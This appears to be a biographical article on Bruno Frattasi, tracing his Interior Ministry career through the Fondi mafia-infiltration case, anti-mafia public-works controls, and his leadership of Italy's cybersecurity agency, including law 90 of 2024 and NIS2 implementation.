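# Bruno Frattasi: from Interior Ministry prefect to head of Italy's cybersecurity agency

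## A prefect's powers and the Fondi case, 1981 to 2009

Bruno Frattasi, born in Naples in 1956, is a career official of Italy's Interior Ministry who ran the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) from March 2023 until he resigned in May 2026, almost a year before his term was due to end. The journalist Perrone reported in *Cybersecurity changes* that he resigned for "personal reasons".

Before heading the agency, Frattasi spent four decades at the Interior Ministry, nearly half of them with the rank of prefect. Prefects are senior ministry officials. Most represent the national government in a province, and others run ministry departments in Rome. In a province, the prefect chairs the committee where local police chiefs plan public security, coordinates the state's response to emergencies, and can start the procedure for removing an elected council.

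The cabinet appoints prefects on the interior minister's proposal, and the President of the Republic signs the decree. The cabinet also decides when a prefect moves from one province to another. A prefect can therefore confront a mayor with the authority of the state, but has none of a judge's protection against the government. Ministers who dislike a prefect's conclusions can decline to act on them, and they also choose the prefect's next post.

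Frattasi took a law degree at the University of Naples Federico II, entered the prefectoral career in 1981 and became a prefect in 2005, according to Decode39's *Bruno Frattasi is the new head of Italy's Cyber Agency*. The biography in Istat's *Scheda accredito relatore/moderatore* (2024), a speaker's form for a statistics conference, lists prefect of Latina among his posts without dates. He was in that post by January 2008 and still there in August 2009. In the same years he coordinated the Major Works Committee, the ministry body that set anti-mafia controls for large public works.

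The province of Latina lies on the coast between Rome and Campania, the home region of the camorra. In a report, the Italian parliament's Antimafia Commission called the province a natural outpost for the camorra's entry into Lazio, the region around Rome. Families of the 'ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, had also settled in the province.

### How the government dissolves a council

Since 1991, Italy's national government has been able to remove an elected local council influenced by organised crime, a measure called dissolution for mafia infiltration. Its rules are in Article 143 of the code on local government. *La linea della palma*, a dossier by the anti-mafia association Avviso Pubblico on councils dissolved in 2022 and 2023, describes the measure as an extraordinary act of prevention. It is not a punishment and does not require a criminal conviction. In 2008 the government needed signs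 of direct or indirect links between local administrators and organised crime, or of pressure on them. The links or pressure had to be serious enough to compromise the council's freedom of decision, its administration or its services, or to do lasting harm to public security.

The procedure has five steps.

1. The prefect sends an access commission into the town hall, under powers that the interior minister delegates, to examine the council's decisions and contracts. When a prefect did this at Salemi in Sicily, the news site Blitz Quotidiano reported, the members were a deputy prefect, a police officer and a carabinieri lieutenant, and they had 90 days.
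2. The commission hands its findings to the prefect, who writes a report to the minister.
3. The minister decides whether to propose dissolution.
4. The cabinet votes on the proposal.
5. The President of the Republic issues the decree. Three commissioners then run the town for 12 to 18 months, or up to 24 in exceptional cases.

In 2008 neither the minister nor the cabinet had a deadline for acting on a prefect's report, so they could leave it unanswered without ever rejecting it. Most deadlines came with a law that parliament passed in July 2009. Under the present rules, according to Avviso Pubblico, the access commission has three months, which the prefect can extend by up to three more. The prefect then has 45 days to report, and the minister's proposal must follow within three months. The 2009 law also made the test stricter by requiring signs of infiltration to be "concrete, unequivocal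 and relevant".

### Fondi, January 2008 to October 2009

Fondi is a town of about 39,000 people in the south of the province. Its economy depends on a wholesale fruit and vegetable market, the MOF, with a turnover of about 800 million euros a year, according to l'Unità, a newspaper close to the opposition Democratic Party. The Tripodo family arrived from Calabria in the 1970s. Its head, Domenico Tripodo, had led one of Calabria's most powerful clans until he fell out with the De Stefano family, who had him killed in a Naples prison in 1976. His sons stayed in Fondi. The regional government's report on organised crime, Regione Lazio (2015), cites the judges of Latina, who said the family met so little resistance because people in a small town with no experience of such figures had no defence against their reputation.

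Blitz Quotidiano reported that Frattasi sent an access commission into Fondi's town hall in January 2008. He signed his request for dissolution on 8 September 2008, so the Antimafia Commission's date of 2009 for the inspection cannot be right. Blitz Quotidiano put the file at 507 pages, covering ten years of police investigations. Other accounts give 5,000 pages, perhaps because they count annexes.

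In the letter to the minister, which l'Unità quoted the following summer, Frattasi called the connections between the Tripodo family and relatives of senior figures at the town hall "highly significant". He gave the example of Antonio Venanzio Tripodo, one of Domenico's sons, who had dealings with the market trader Franco Peppe, a cousin of the mayor, Luigi Parisella.

Family ties of this kind prove little by themselves. At the time, no arrest or court document confirmed the links that Frattasi described, and no member of the council or the town's executive was under investigation for mafia offences. These two facts were the ministers' main argument for waiting. The columnist Marco Travaglio, who thought the government's conduct indefensible, conceded both in a piece that Blitz Quotidiano excerpted years later.

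The minister was Roberto Maroni, in Silvio Berlusconi's centre-right government, and Fondi's mayor belonged to Berlusconi's party. Maroni ordered a further inquiry, which reached the same conclusions as the prefect's, according to l'Unità (2009). The newspaper also repeated a claim that Claudio Fazzone, the senator who backed the mayor, had gone to the ministry as soon as the request arrived. That claim needs caution because it came from the local paper Latina Oggi, whose publisher, Senator Giuseppe Ciarrapico, was Fazzone's rival in the same party. Fazzone had filed some forty defamation complaints against Ciarrapico. Fazzone maintained that Fondi had no mafia problem.

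Sources disagree on when Maroni proposed dissolution. On 12 April 2009 l'Unità wrote that he had signed the measure a few days earlier, seven months after receiving the report. The same newspaper gave February in a timeline it printed that August, while Blitz Quotidiano says he declared his support on 15 May. Early April seems most likely, because the April article was written closest to the event. Whichever date is right, by late spring both the prefect and the interior minister had asked for dissolution, and only the cabinet's vote was still needed.

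Police made the arrests on 6 July 2009. Rome's anti-mafia prosecutors had obtained 17 custody orders against alleged mafiosi, businesspeople, local politicians and town officials, according to *Attentati a Fondi* by the regional councillor Laurelli (2009). Police also seized assets worth nine million euros. Riccardo Izzi, who had run public works in the town's executive until February 2008, went to jail. Two senior municipal managers and the two top officers of the municipal police went under house arrest.

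On 24 July the cabinet dissolved the councils of two other towns, Fabrizia and Vallelunga Pratameno, but still did not act on Fondi. In August Berlusconi said there was no proof. The national secretary of Unadir, a union of Interior Ministry officials, told l'Unità that no head of government had ever before contradicted both a prefect and an interior minister, and asked for a meeting with Berlusconi.

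On 2 October the cabinet postponed the matter again. Parisella resigned late that evening, and 16 councillors of his majority followed the next morning, ending the council. Parisella said he could no longer bear the pressure from politicians and the press. Within days the cabinet appointed an ordinary commissioner, an official who stands in for the mayor until the next election, and set the vote for March 2010, alongside the regional elections. Blitz Quotidiano noted that this arrangement allowed anyone who had resigned to stand again, even while under investigation.

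### The government's reasons and the reply

Berlusconi's objection about proof had some force in September 2008, when Frattasi's case rested on police files and family ties, but much less after the arrests of July 2009. He was also asking for the level of proof a criminal court would require, although parliament had designed the measure to work before any trial. But a prefect's report does not bind the cabinet, and ministers had a right to ask whether the evidence justified removing a town's elected government for a year or more.

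Maroni gave a different reason in October, saying that the government had chosen to "give the floor back to the sovereign people" rather than impose 18 months of commissioners. An election within six months was a respectable aim for a town whose council had already gone, but a caretaker has no mandate to remove the sources of mafia influence from the administration, as commissioners appointed after a dissolution do. Several of the people arrested in July were also permanent staff, whom no election would replace. *Comune di Fondi* (2010), a letter to Maroni from the police officials' association ANFP, has a subject line calling the failure to dissolve the council an error. It argues that mafia groups often gain more from their hold on officials than from politicians, because officials face less risk of turnover. The letter is useful for that argument, but it contains no new evidence about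 Fondi itself.

The government was willing to impose long commissionerships elsewhere. In late November 2009 the cabinet dissolved the council of Furnari, in Sicily, on Maroni's proposal and placed the town under commissioners for 18 months, as Gazzetta del Sud's *Sciolto il Consiglio* (2009) reported. President Giorgio Napolitano then issued the decree, as the law provides, Berlusconi countersigned it, and the local prefect had it served on the mayor in mid-December, according to Gazzetta del Sud's *Clan mafiosi e politica tutti gli affari nella relazione dei ministro Maroni* (2009). Furnari's council had not resigned first, which may explain part of the difference from Fondi.

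The resignations gave the cabinet a way out of the dispute but did not legally oblige ministers to take it. Under Article 143, the government can dissolve a council for infiltration even after its members have resigned, so that administrators cannot escape the measure by leaving first. In the Camera dei deputati report, the Antimafia Commission wrote that the cabinet had been unable to decide because the council had already lapsed. This is hard to reconcile with Article 143 or with Maroni's own account, in which the government made a choice.

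The opposition attacked the decision on this ground. Pina Picierno of the Democratic Party predicted that mayors and councillors elsewhere would now resign whenever dissolution threatened. Antonio Di Pietro, leader of the Italy of Values party, called the decision shameful and said it confirmed collusion between politics and the mafia. He said the prefect too had certified dangerous complicity in Fondi's administration. The Democratic members of the Antimafia Commission said that by contradicting Frattasi, the government had left him and the police exposed.

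### What the courts established

The first stage of the trial that followed the arrests ended on 19 December 2011, when the court of Latina sentenced the brothers Carmelo and Venanzio Tripodo to 15 years in prison and Carmelo's brother-in-law, Aldo Trani, to 13. It convicted Izzi as an outside accomplice, meaning someone who helps a mafia association without belonging to it. The prosecutors' summary, which the Antimafia Commission reprinted in the Camera dei deputati report, describes how the group worked. Venanzio Tripodo decided which traders could operate in the wholesale market, secured transport to and from Calabria and Sicily for certain traders only, and collected debts by force. Carmelo Tripodo and Trani ran cleaning and funeral companies. Between 2003 and 2007 the town gave numerous service contracts almost exclusively to those companies, without tenders. Often officials simply ordered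 payment, and no record showed who had awarded the work or why.

Frattasi had reported this kind of infiltration in 2008. The judges based their findings on wiretaps, surveillance and the testimony of former clan members rather than on family relationships. Regione Lazio describes the judgment against the Tripodo-Trani clan as final. It also cites a Rome appeal court ruling of 26 June 2013 for the clan's relations with leading figures in the town hall, which lasted until at least 2008. Anti-mafia investigators later confiscated property worth more than ten million euros from Franco Peppe, the trader in Frattasi's letter. The property included a villa, 36 plots of land and shares in 11 companies. The investigators traced his business with the Tripodos back to 1999, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

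The rulings support the prefect's claims about the clan and the contracts more clearly than his claims about the mayor. In their summary of the convictions, the prosecutors named only one local politician, Izzi, and did not mention Parisella, the mayor.

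## Public-works controls and senior Interior Ministry posts, 2003 to 2023

For ten years, including his time as prefect of Latina, Frattasi also coordinated the Major Works Committee in Rome. The interior minister created it in March 2003, jointly with the ministers of justice and infrastructure. It had 17 members, according to Polizia di Stato's *Iniziative di prevenzione e contrasto alle infiltrazioni mafiose*: four each from the Interior, Infrastructure and Economy ministries, three from the public contracts authority and two from the national anti-mafia prosecutors' office. Frattasi was one of the Interior Ministry's four. The committee issued its guidelines under its own name, so he deserves some of the credit for them, but probably not all.

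In a slide presentation, *Trasparenza e legalità nei contratti pubblici*, Frattasi explained that large works attract mafia groups because the groups want a share of the public money and have cash to launder, which gives them an advantage over competitors in financial difficulty. Under the ordinary rules, prefects made full inquiries only for larger contracts, while smaller ones needed a simpler certificate. A haulier with mafia backers could therefore escape a full inquiry if its subcontract was small.

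### Checks on every firm

The committee first closed this gap in Abruzzo, after the earthquake of 6 April 2009. Between July 2009 and January 2012, it published four sets of guidelines for the reconstruction. It then adapted the model for Expo 2015, the world's fair in Milan, and for the area around Emilia damaged by two earthquakes in May 2012. In both cases, parliament expressly allowed the committee to depart from the ordinary anti-mafia regulation.

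The Expo guidelines, published in Gazzetta Ufficiale (2011), extended the full inquiry to every firm in the supply chain, whatever the size or type of its contract. Local agreements could exempt only purchases of everyday supplies, up to 50,000 euros a quarter. The committee also made the prefect of Milan responsible for all decisions, including those on firms based in other provinces, which their home prefectures would normally have made.

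Inquiries on this scale could have stopped the building work, so the committee divided them into two steps. First, officials searched the police database, criminal records and pending charges for formal measures against the firm. If they found none, the prefect could give a provisional clearance and the firm could sign its contract. Police then looked for less visible signs of infiltration, which take longer to establish. If they found any, the prefect issued an anti-mafia ban, which shuts a firm out of public contracts and, like the dissolution of a council, does not require a conviction. The firm lost the contract and paid a penalty of 5% of its value, meant to deter others and to compensate whoever had to find a replacement in the middle of the job.

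This arrangement risks letting a suspect firm work on site and earn money before the second step ends. The prefect of Milan could withhold the provisional clearance if the firm's home prefecture had concerns. In the guidelines for Emilia (Ministero dell'Interno, *Linee Guida antimafia di cui all'articolo 5-bis, comma 4*, 2012), the committee also dealt with public clients who might prefer to keep a firm after a ban. The law allowed this, but the committee accepted it only for an essential service that nobody could quickly replace, or for a job that was almost finished.

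Other rules covered the building site. The Expo company kept a register of every firm, with its contract, its bank account and any change of owner or manager. Each week the main contractor sent police a list of the firms, vehicles and workers due on site, and the police compared it with what they found. The committee considered the construction phase especially exposed to extortion, which was sometimes violent, and suspected that criminals also used the hiring of labourers as a disguised form of extortion. A contractor who failed to report an extortion attempt could lose the contract.

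Prefectures also kept "white lists" of suppliers that had passed the full inquiry. They covered the trades most vulnerable to mafia control, such as quarrying, concrete, earth-moving and waste disposal. These are local businesses, and a builder often has few alternatives nearby. Joining was voluntary, and the prefecture repeated its checks every six months.

Removal from a white list had the same effect as a ban. When police suspected infiltration, the prefecture could in principle remove a firm without warning, because the evidence came from confidential police work. The committee recommended some caution, since the same prefecture had earlier cleared the firm. It suggested a hearing, but officials could withhold part of the evidence, so this gave limited protection to a company whose survival depended on public works.

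For Emilia, the committee added a stage of checks before building began. Prefectures examined who had bought and sold the land over the previous two years, in case mafia buyers had acquired it to claim compensation. They also had to monitor nearby quarries and cement plants that had no contract on the project. Parliament had extended the checks to private owners who rebuilt with public money.

The best evidence of results comes from Milan, where the prefect, Paolo Tronca, issued 84 bans for the Expo. In *Infrastrutture, più controlli antimafia*, part of the same Il Sole 24 Ore dossier as Arona (2015), Marco Ludovico called this a record and gave part of the credit to the committee's guidelines. The bans show that prefects used the new powers, but not how many mafia-linked firms got through. Frattasi had also handed the committee to Alessandra Guidi before the last Expo guidelines of July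 2014. The white lists were less successful. According to the same dossier, a national version introduced in 2013 never came into full use, partly because the law did not make clear whether firms had to join.

### Tracking a payment

Even a complete register of firms does not show where money goes after a contractor has paid its suppliers. From 2010, Italian law required public-works contractors to use dedicated accounts and traceable payments. But to see the payments, investigators still had to ask each bank for statements, which took time.

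The C.A.P.A.C.I. project was meant to collect the same information automatically. The initials stand for "Creation of Automated Procedures Against Criminal Infiltration in public contracts" and spell the name of the town near Palermo where the mafia killed the magistrate Giovanni Falcone in 1992. Falcone had built cases partly by going through thousands of bank documents. The Interior Ministry proposed the project to the European Commission together with CBI, a consortium of Italian banks, and Formez, a public training body, and the EU funded it between 2012 and 2014. The project built on an earlier Italian trial, which began in 2009 on a section of Rome's Metro C.

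For example, the main contractor on a metro line might owe money to an earth-moving firm. Both companies have opened bank accounts only for this project and authorised their banks to share the details. The contractor pays by SEPA transfer, the standard European bank transfer, and enters a code that identifies the public project. Its bank makes the payment and sends a record through CBI's network to the economic policy department of the prime minister's office (Dipe), which manages the database.

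The record is stored with those of all other payments that carry the same project code. When the earth-moving firm buys gravel from a quarry, it pays from its own dedicated account and uses the code again, so an investigator can trace that payment too without visiting a bank. The investigator can also sort payments by size, type of recipient or the financial centre where the money arrived. A firm that pays outside the system risks a fine of 5% of the transaction.

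Accounts differ on how far the system could detect suspicious payments by itself. Frattasi presented automatic alerts as one of its main benefits, saying the software would detect unusual flows and notify investigators. The people who ran it described a more limited tool. CBI's director, Liliana Fratini Passi, told Il Sole 24 Ore that the consortium supplied the data and that anomalies emerged when the police searched them. Ferruccio Sepe, the head of Dipe, said the purpose was essentially repressive and not preventive, meaning that it helped investigators who already suspected a firm. On their account, C.A.P.A.C.I. was mainly a much faster way to consult bank records, which was useful but less than Frattasi had promised.

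The trials covered about 7,000 accounts and led to reports to the authorities on 23 suspicious transactions, according to the Arona dossier. Without the total number of payments or the outcome of the reports, these figures do not show how well the system identified criminal money. Arona concluded that the experiment had worked. Parliament had evidently thought so too, because in 2014 it made the monitoring compulsory for all strategic works.

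The wider system started slowly. By December 2015 the managers of 60 projects had signed the necessary agreements, although the banks said about 200 works were under the obligation. The dossier also says 80,000 accounts were being monitored, but this is exactly 200 works multiplied by an average of 400 firms each, so it looks like an estimate of full coverage rather than a count. Two builders' associations, Ance and Ancpl, complained that companies normally paid wages from a single account for all their sites, and that nobody had defined where a supply chain ended. They feared many lawsuits would follow. Sepe acknowledged the problems and promised a meeting.

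### Six posts in eleven years

After his posting in Latina, Frattasi ran the ministry office that coordinates and plans the work of Italy's police forces. From December 2011 he held six senior posts in succession, under six interior ministers and seven prime ministers.

| Post | From | Interior ministers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the minister's secretariat | December 2011 | Anna Maria Cancellieri (no party) | Mario Monti (no party) |
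| Director of the legislative office | April 2012 | Cancellieri; Angelino Alfano (centre-right) | Monti; Enrico Letta and Matteo Renzi (Democratic Party) |
| Head of the fire and rescue department | August 2016 | Alfano; Marco Minniti (Democratic Party); Matteo Salvini (League) | Renzi; Paolo Gentiloni (Democratic Party); Giuseppe Conte (with Five Star and the League) |
| Director of the confiscated assets agency | January 2019 | Salvini; Luciana Lamorgese (no party) | Conte (with the League, then with the Democratic Party) |
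| Chief of cabinet | 2020 | Lamorgese | Conte; Mario Draghi (no party, broad coalition) |
| Prefect of Rome | October 2022 | Matteo Piantedosi (no party) | Giorgia Meloni (Brothers of Italy) |

Prefects normally stay when governments change, but ministers fill the posts in their own offices with people they trust. Frattasi held three of these posts, under Cancellieri, Alfano and Lamorgese.

Frattasi led the minister's secretariat for less than four months. The secretariat organises the minister's work and correspondence and makes few decisions of its own. On 2 April 2012 he became director of legislative affairs and parliamentary relations, according to the biography in ANSA's *Vigili fuoco* (2016). His new office prepares the ministry's bills and decrees and follows them through parliament. The security legislation of those years should not be attributed to him, because ministers and parliament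 decide what becomes law.

He specialised in anti-mafia documentation, the clearances and bans that prefects issue to firms, and published several specialist essays on it, according to AvioNews' *Frattasi head of Italian cybersecurity*. In December 2015 he explained to Il Sole 24 Ore how a planned national database would change the procedure. The public client would get the clearance at once if a search found nothing against a firm; otherwise the automatic procedure would stop and the client would have to apply to the prefecture. He said that, under a general principle of Italy's privacy code, no authority could ban a firm on the strength of a database search.

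On 10 August 2016 the cabinet put Frattasi in charge of the fire and rescue department on Alfano's proposal. The department's head is a prefect, who oversees staff, money, training and equipment. The national fire corps is commanded by a career firefighter, who at that time was Gioacchino Giomi. Giomi and the crews therefore deserve more credit for field operations than Frattasi does.

In January 2017 the corps took over forest firefighting from the State Forestry Corps, and that summer its crews responded to more than 100,000 vegetation fires. In *Estate di fuoco*, an editorial for the service's magazine, Noi Vigili del Fuoco, Frattasi wrote that he admired the firefighters' courage but distrusted the habit of calling them heroes. He argued that calling them heroes let the country neglect the corps in ordinary times and rediscover it after each disaster. He wanted steady investment in skills,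 staff and equipment, and ended with a plea for "healthy, constant and blessed normality".

When Frattasi arrived, the firefighters' union Conapo asked him to address firefighters' pay, which it called the lowest of any state corps. It made much the same complaint to his successor in January 2019. The union evidently saw little progress on this issue, though a department head cannot set pay alone.

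On 17 January 2019, the cabinet moved Frattasi to the agency for confiscated assets on Salvini's proposal (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2019). The agency manages property that courts have taken from organised crime and decides who receives it. For example, a villa may go to a town council for social housing, and a viable company may return to the market.

That July, Frattasi described what he had found there to parliament's Antimafia Commission (Commissione antimafia, *Audizione del Direttore dell'Agenzia nazionale per l'amministrazione e la destinazione dei beni*, 2019). The agency had started with 30 staff, half the number that the state property agency had used for only part of the same work. Parliament had since authorised 200, but to avoid extra costs, staff could transfer only if their old employer gave up both the post and its funding. Seven people had transferred that month, and another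 70 were to be recruited through a public competition whose timing Frattasi did not control. He told the commission that parliament had been too strict about spending for a body that managed thousands of properties and companies.

Two decisions were more clearly his own. He had just adopted a regulation that put managers in charge of the offices in Milan, Naples, Reggio Calabria and Palermo and gave those offices the full range of the agency's functions. He was also preparing a rule for charities. A recent law allowed them to ask the agency directly for a building but did not settle who would then own it. Frattasi wanted each charity to find a region, city or town willing to take ownership. This would have solved the legal problem, but it would also have let an unsympathetic council block a project. He assured the commission that the agency would apply the rule sensibly.

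He also spoke about La Balzana, a farm in Campania that had belonged to the Casalesi, a camorra clan. The day before the hearing he had gone there with the minister for the South, Barbara Lezzi, to discuss public money for basic infrastructure. The plan was to turn it into a farm park that would grow and sell local produce and employ young people. Frattasi hoped it would be the first of a series across Italy, but only Campania had so far adopted a regional strategy for confiscated property.

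**Chief of cabinet.** Frattasi must have left the agency to become Lamorgese's chief of cabinet in 2020, after 21 February. *Il lavoro sui beni confiscati alla criminalità organizzata* (2020), by Friuli Venezia Giulia's regional anti-mafia observatory (Osservatorio antimafia FVG), records that he attended a meeting on that date as the agency's director. AvioNews also has him at the agency until 2020. Some profiles wrongly date the move to 2019, perhaps because Lamorgese became minister in September of that year.

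Lamorgese had been chief of cabinet herself, under Alfano, while Frattasi was running the legislative office. A chief of cabinet turns the minister's decisions into instructions for the departments and for prefects around the country. Blitz Quotidiano reported that, after a weekend of crowded streets during the Covid-19 pandemic, Frattasi sent prefects a circular asking them to call urgent meetings of their public security committees. They were to agree measures with mayors, which could include closing streets and squares. The circular also noted that a significant number of people had not been wearing masks. Frattasi signed it on the ministry's behalf, and the power to close public places came from a government decree, so the circular is better evidence of what the post involved than of his personal views on the pandemic.

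**Prefect of Rome.** When Meloni's government took office in October 2022, Piantedosi left his post as prefect of Rome to become interior minister. The cabinet named Frattasi to replace him at the same meeting where it appointed its undersecretaries, according to the builders' association ANCE (2022). Frattasi, who had earlier been prefect of Latina, held the Rome post for about four months, until the government chose him to lead ACN in March 2023.

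## Appointment to the cybersecurity agency and its new powers, 2023 to 2024

### An agency under the prime minister

The agency, ACN, was less than two years old when Frattasi took over. Mario Draghi's government had created it in June 2021 through decree-law 82, an emergency measure that took effect immediately and that parliament confirmed in August. ACN took over most of the cybersecurity work that several offices had shared, including the Ministry of Economic Development, the digital agency AgID and DIS, the department that coordinates Italy's intelligence services.

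The Presidente della Repubblica's *Decreto-legge 14 giugno 2021, n. 82* (2021) sets out the tasks of the agency, known as ACN. ACN drafts the national cybersecurity strategy, certifies products and approves cloud services for public bodies. Its response team, CSIRT Italia, helps victims of attacks restore their systems. ACN also inspects the public and private bodies in the "national cybersecurity perimeter", whose networks support essential state functions, and can fine those that break the rules.

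Draghi's government wanted ACN to work closely with the intelligence services but remain separate from them. Senato della Repubblica e Camera dei deputati's *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di cybersicurezza* (2021), a guide for members of parliament, explains that the government set up a separate cybersecurity committee because the existing committee of ministers for intelligence handled highly classified material under slow procedures. The Chamber of Deputies then deleted a clause that would have let the prime minister invite the three intelligence chiefs to the new committee's meetings.

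The prime minister appoints and dismisses ACN's director after a cabinet vote. Parliament's intelligence oversight committee, Copasir, must receive notice of an appointment but cannot block it. The prime minister may leave most other decisions to the delegated undersecretary and can take them back at any time. Under Giorgia Meloni, the undersecretary was Alfredo Mantovano. A director serves for up to four years, renewable for up to four more. Candidates may be senior judges, state lawyers, top civil servants, professors or people from outside the public sector. They need documented high-level experience managing innovation, but not a technical degree.

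### Baldoni's resignation and the choice of a prefect

The first director, Roberto Baldoni, was a professor of computer science at Sapienza University in Rome who had spent almost four years as deputy head of DIS. He writes on *Roberto Baldoni's home page* that he led the group that drafted the 2019 law on the cybersecurity perimeter and the work that led to ACN's creation. He resigned as director on 6 March 2023.

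Three days later, la Repubblica reported that Mantovano had decided on the change without consulting some of the ministers concerned. Unnamed ministers said he made it because Baldoni disagreed with him about the agency's strategy and because he thought Baldoni was too close to Franco Gabrielli, the delegated undersecretary under Draghi. These ministers were annoyed that Mantovano had bypassed them, which may have influenced their account.

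Terzogiornale, a news and comment site hostile to the change, gave another explanation. It wrote that, according to Meloni's staff, she was unhappy with how the agency had handled cyberattacks on Italian targets during her visit to Kyiv. Both explanations may be true, but neither came from a named official. Startmag's *Who is Andrea Quacivi, the new head of the cybersecurity agency* later reported only that the government had not much appreciated Baldoni.

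The government replaced him quickly. By 8 March Il Foglio had named Frattasi as one of two favourites, and that evening Mantovano briefed Copasir for an hour. The cabinet met the next day in Cutro, the Calabrian town near which a migrant boat had sunk in February, to approve an immigration decree. It also appointed Frattasi, on the proposal of Meloni and the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi. The communiqué records the appointment in one sentence and gives no reason for choosing him (Consiglio dei ministri, 2023).

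Terzogiornale objected that the government was removing one of Italy's leading experts while the agency had only a third of its planned staff of at least 650. It considered the vacancies one reason the country was so exposed to hackers. Its main fear was that a director chosen by Mantovano would give the government power over the managers of banks, telephone operators and state-controlled companies such as Eni and Enel, because ACN's security checks affect them all.

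The concern about expertise was reasonable, because a director without technical training depends on his staff to judge whether a supplier's assurances are sound or how serious a flaw is. The political argument is a weaker objection to Frattasi in particular, since Draghi's government had put the agency under the prime minister from the start, and Baldoni had answered to the same office.

The best argument for appointing a career administrator is the work that awaited him. Decode39's profile of the new director singled out the management of European funds and the growing number of attacks. He also had to recruit several hundred people and persuade hospitals and town halls to follow new rules. Frattasi had faced staff shortages at the confiscated assets agency and had spent much of his career getting local bodies to apply national policy. His closest experience of managing innovation was C.A.P.A.C.I.,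 the project for tracking payments on public works.

### Staff and recovery money

Frattasi inherited a plan to expand the agency. In September 2022 his predecessor, Baldoni, had told Decode39 that it had just over 100 employees and would have 300 by the end of 2023. Baldoni says he had recruited 170 people by the time he left, and that another 60 had passed the selection process. In April 2024 Frattasi reported a staff of about 300, with a target of 600 by the end of 2026. He had kept to Baldoni's timetable, and the 60 people already selected may account for nearly half of the increase after Baldoni left.

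The EU recovery money was also part of an existing plan. Decode39 reported 623 million euros for the defences of public administrations, but the parliamentary guide gives a total of 622 million and a wider purpose. Of that total, 241 million was for national cybersecurity infrastructure, 231 million for the main operational structures of the perimeter, and 150 million for cyber defence at the Interior, Defence and Justice ministries, the finance police and the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

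According to Business24, Baldoni had 77 projects worth 28 million euros under way in central government and constitutional bodies by mid-2022. Most of the spending was therefore still to come. The plan also set targets for the end of 2024, including at least ten laboratories to test technology and 30 completed security inspections. At least five security operations centres, where technicians watch networks for attacks, had to share their data with a national "HyperSOC". In April 2024 Frattasi still described the HyperSOC as a future system that would start with data from finance, energy and digital services for public bodies.

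### The evidence of April 2024 and law 90

In early 2024 the government proposed a law to make more public bodies report cyberattacks and to increase the penalties for computer crime. Mantovano argued for it before members of parliament on 31 January. According to Camera dei deputati's *Sintesi degli interventi degli auditi e tabella* (2025), he said that the existing penalties were inadequate and that nobody had settled a conflict between investigators and technicians. Prosecutors want a crime scene left untouched, whereas ACN wants to get a hospital or ministry working again as soon as possible.

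On 3 April 2024 Frattasi gave written evidence on the bill to two committees of the Chamber of Deputies (Frattasi, 2024, *Audizione del Direttore generale Pref. Bruno Frattasi*). He supported the bill throughout and proposed no amendments. He used most of the twelve pages to answer experts who had criticised the bill at earlier hearings.

Some experts criticised the bill's timing. Italy had until October 2024 to apply NIS2, the EU directive that requires important public and private bodies to manage cyber risk and report incidents, but the bill imposed some of these duties on local government immediately. The experts wanted to wait so that local bodies could prepare. Frattasi replied that attackers were already targeting them. In the preceding months, his staff had helped health authorities in Matera, Modena, Turin, Alessandria and La Spezia, a university hospital in Naples, the regions of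 Campania and Umbria, and the city of Ferrara.

He considered the reporting duty the most important part of the bill. ACN can warn other possible victims only if it knows about an attack, and a body that reports one also gets help from CSIRT Italia. He argued that because an intruder can use a poorly protected town hall to reach other networks, local systems were a matter of national security and the state could legislate for them. He presented fines as a last resort for bodies that repeatedly failed to comply.

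Frattasi was less convincing on funding. The bill provided no new money, and he said the organisations concerned should generally be mature enough to absorb what he called a limited impact. Yet he had just justified the bill by describing local government as a possible weak point in the country's defences. His better answer was that ACN had recently offered 50 million euros in recovery funds to the bodies covered by the bill and would soon offer another 50 million. He also suggested that these bodies could save money by giving the new post of cybersecurity contact to the manager already responsible for their digital services.

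Frattasi had his own interest in the bill's article on staff, because private companies could outbid ACN for specialists even though its salaries were among the highest in the public sector. The bill barred employees from leaving for private cybersecurity work within two years of completing advanced training paid for by the agency, which he thought was a reasonable balance.

Parliament passed the bill in June as law 90 of 2024 and kept most of what he had defended. The duty to report covers central government, regions, metropolitan cities, regional capitals and other towns of more than 100,000 people, local health authorities, larger public transport companies and certain companies these bodies own. All of them must send a first alert within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a full notification within 72 hours. ACN can inspect a body that fails to report, and can fine it 25,000 to 125,000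 euros if it fails again within five years.

The law also lets ACN act before an attack. When it warns a body about a specific weakness, the body normally has 15 days to make the recommended repairs. If it does not, it faces the same range of fines, unless it can show technical or organisational reasons for the delay. Parliament kept the two-year limit on staff departures and set up a national cryptography centre inside the agency. It left out an article on AI that Frattasi had defended, but returned to the subject in Law 132/2025.

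Parliament lengthened several prison terms for computer crime and created a specific offence of extortion by cyberattack, with a sentence of six to twelve years. Frattasi hoped that harsher penalties would deter attackers but offered no evidence that they would.

Frattasi addressed the conflict that Mantovano had described, telling the committees that the bill gave proper weight to restoring services and let ACN and prosecutors settle the details case by case. The final law gave ACN more information about attacks, but it also lets a prosecutor postpone the agency's repair work to avoid serious harm to an investigation. The prime minister can also postpone this work at the request of the intelligence services, after hearing from ACN's director.

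### How Italy applied NIS2

The government applied the whole directive through legislative decree 138 of 4 September 2024. Italy was one of the few EU countries to meet the October deadline. The earlier directive had covered a few hundred operators of essential services in Italy. The new rules apply to 18 sectors, including energy, transport, banking, health, food, chemicals, waste and parts of manufacturing, and to much of the public administration.

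A company in one of these sectors must register on ACN's website if it has at least 50 employees, or if its annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed 10 million euros. Some companies, including telephone operators and those that manage internet domain names, must register whatever their size. ACN then decides which organizations are covered and classifies them as "essential" or "important" entities. Essential entities are mostly central government bodies and large companies in the most critical sectors, and they face closer supervision and higher fines.

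More than 30,000 organisations registered in the first round, and about 22,000 bodies came under the agency's supervision. Even with 600 employees, ACN would have one employee for every 37 bodies, and many of its staff do other work. It can inspect only a small share of them each year, so the system depends heavily on organisations reporting their own problems.

They must report any incident that causes, or could cause, serious disruption or financial loss, or considerable harm to others. For example, if a food manufacturer with 80 employees discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals have encrypted its servers, it has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to alert CSIRT Italia and say whether it suspects a crime. CSIRT Italia should reply within a day where possible, with advice if the company asks for it. The company must send a first assessment of the damage by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Within a month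 of sending that assessment, it must deliver a final report on the likely cause and the measures it has taken.

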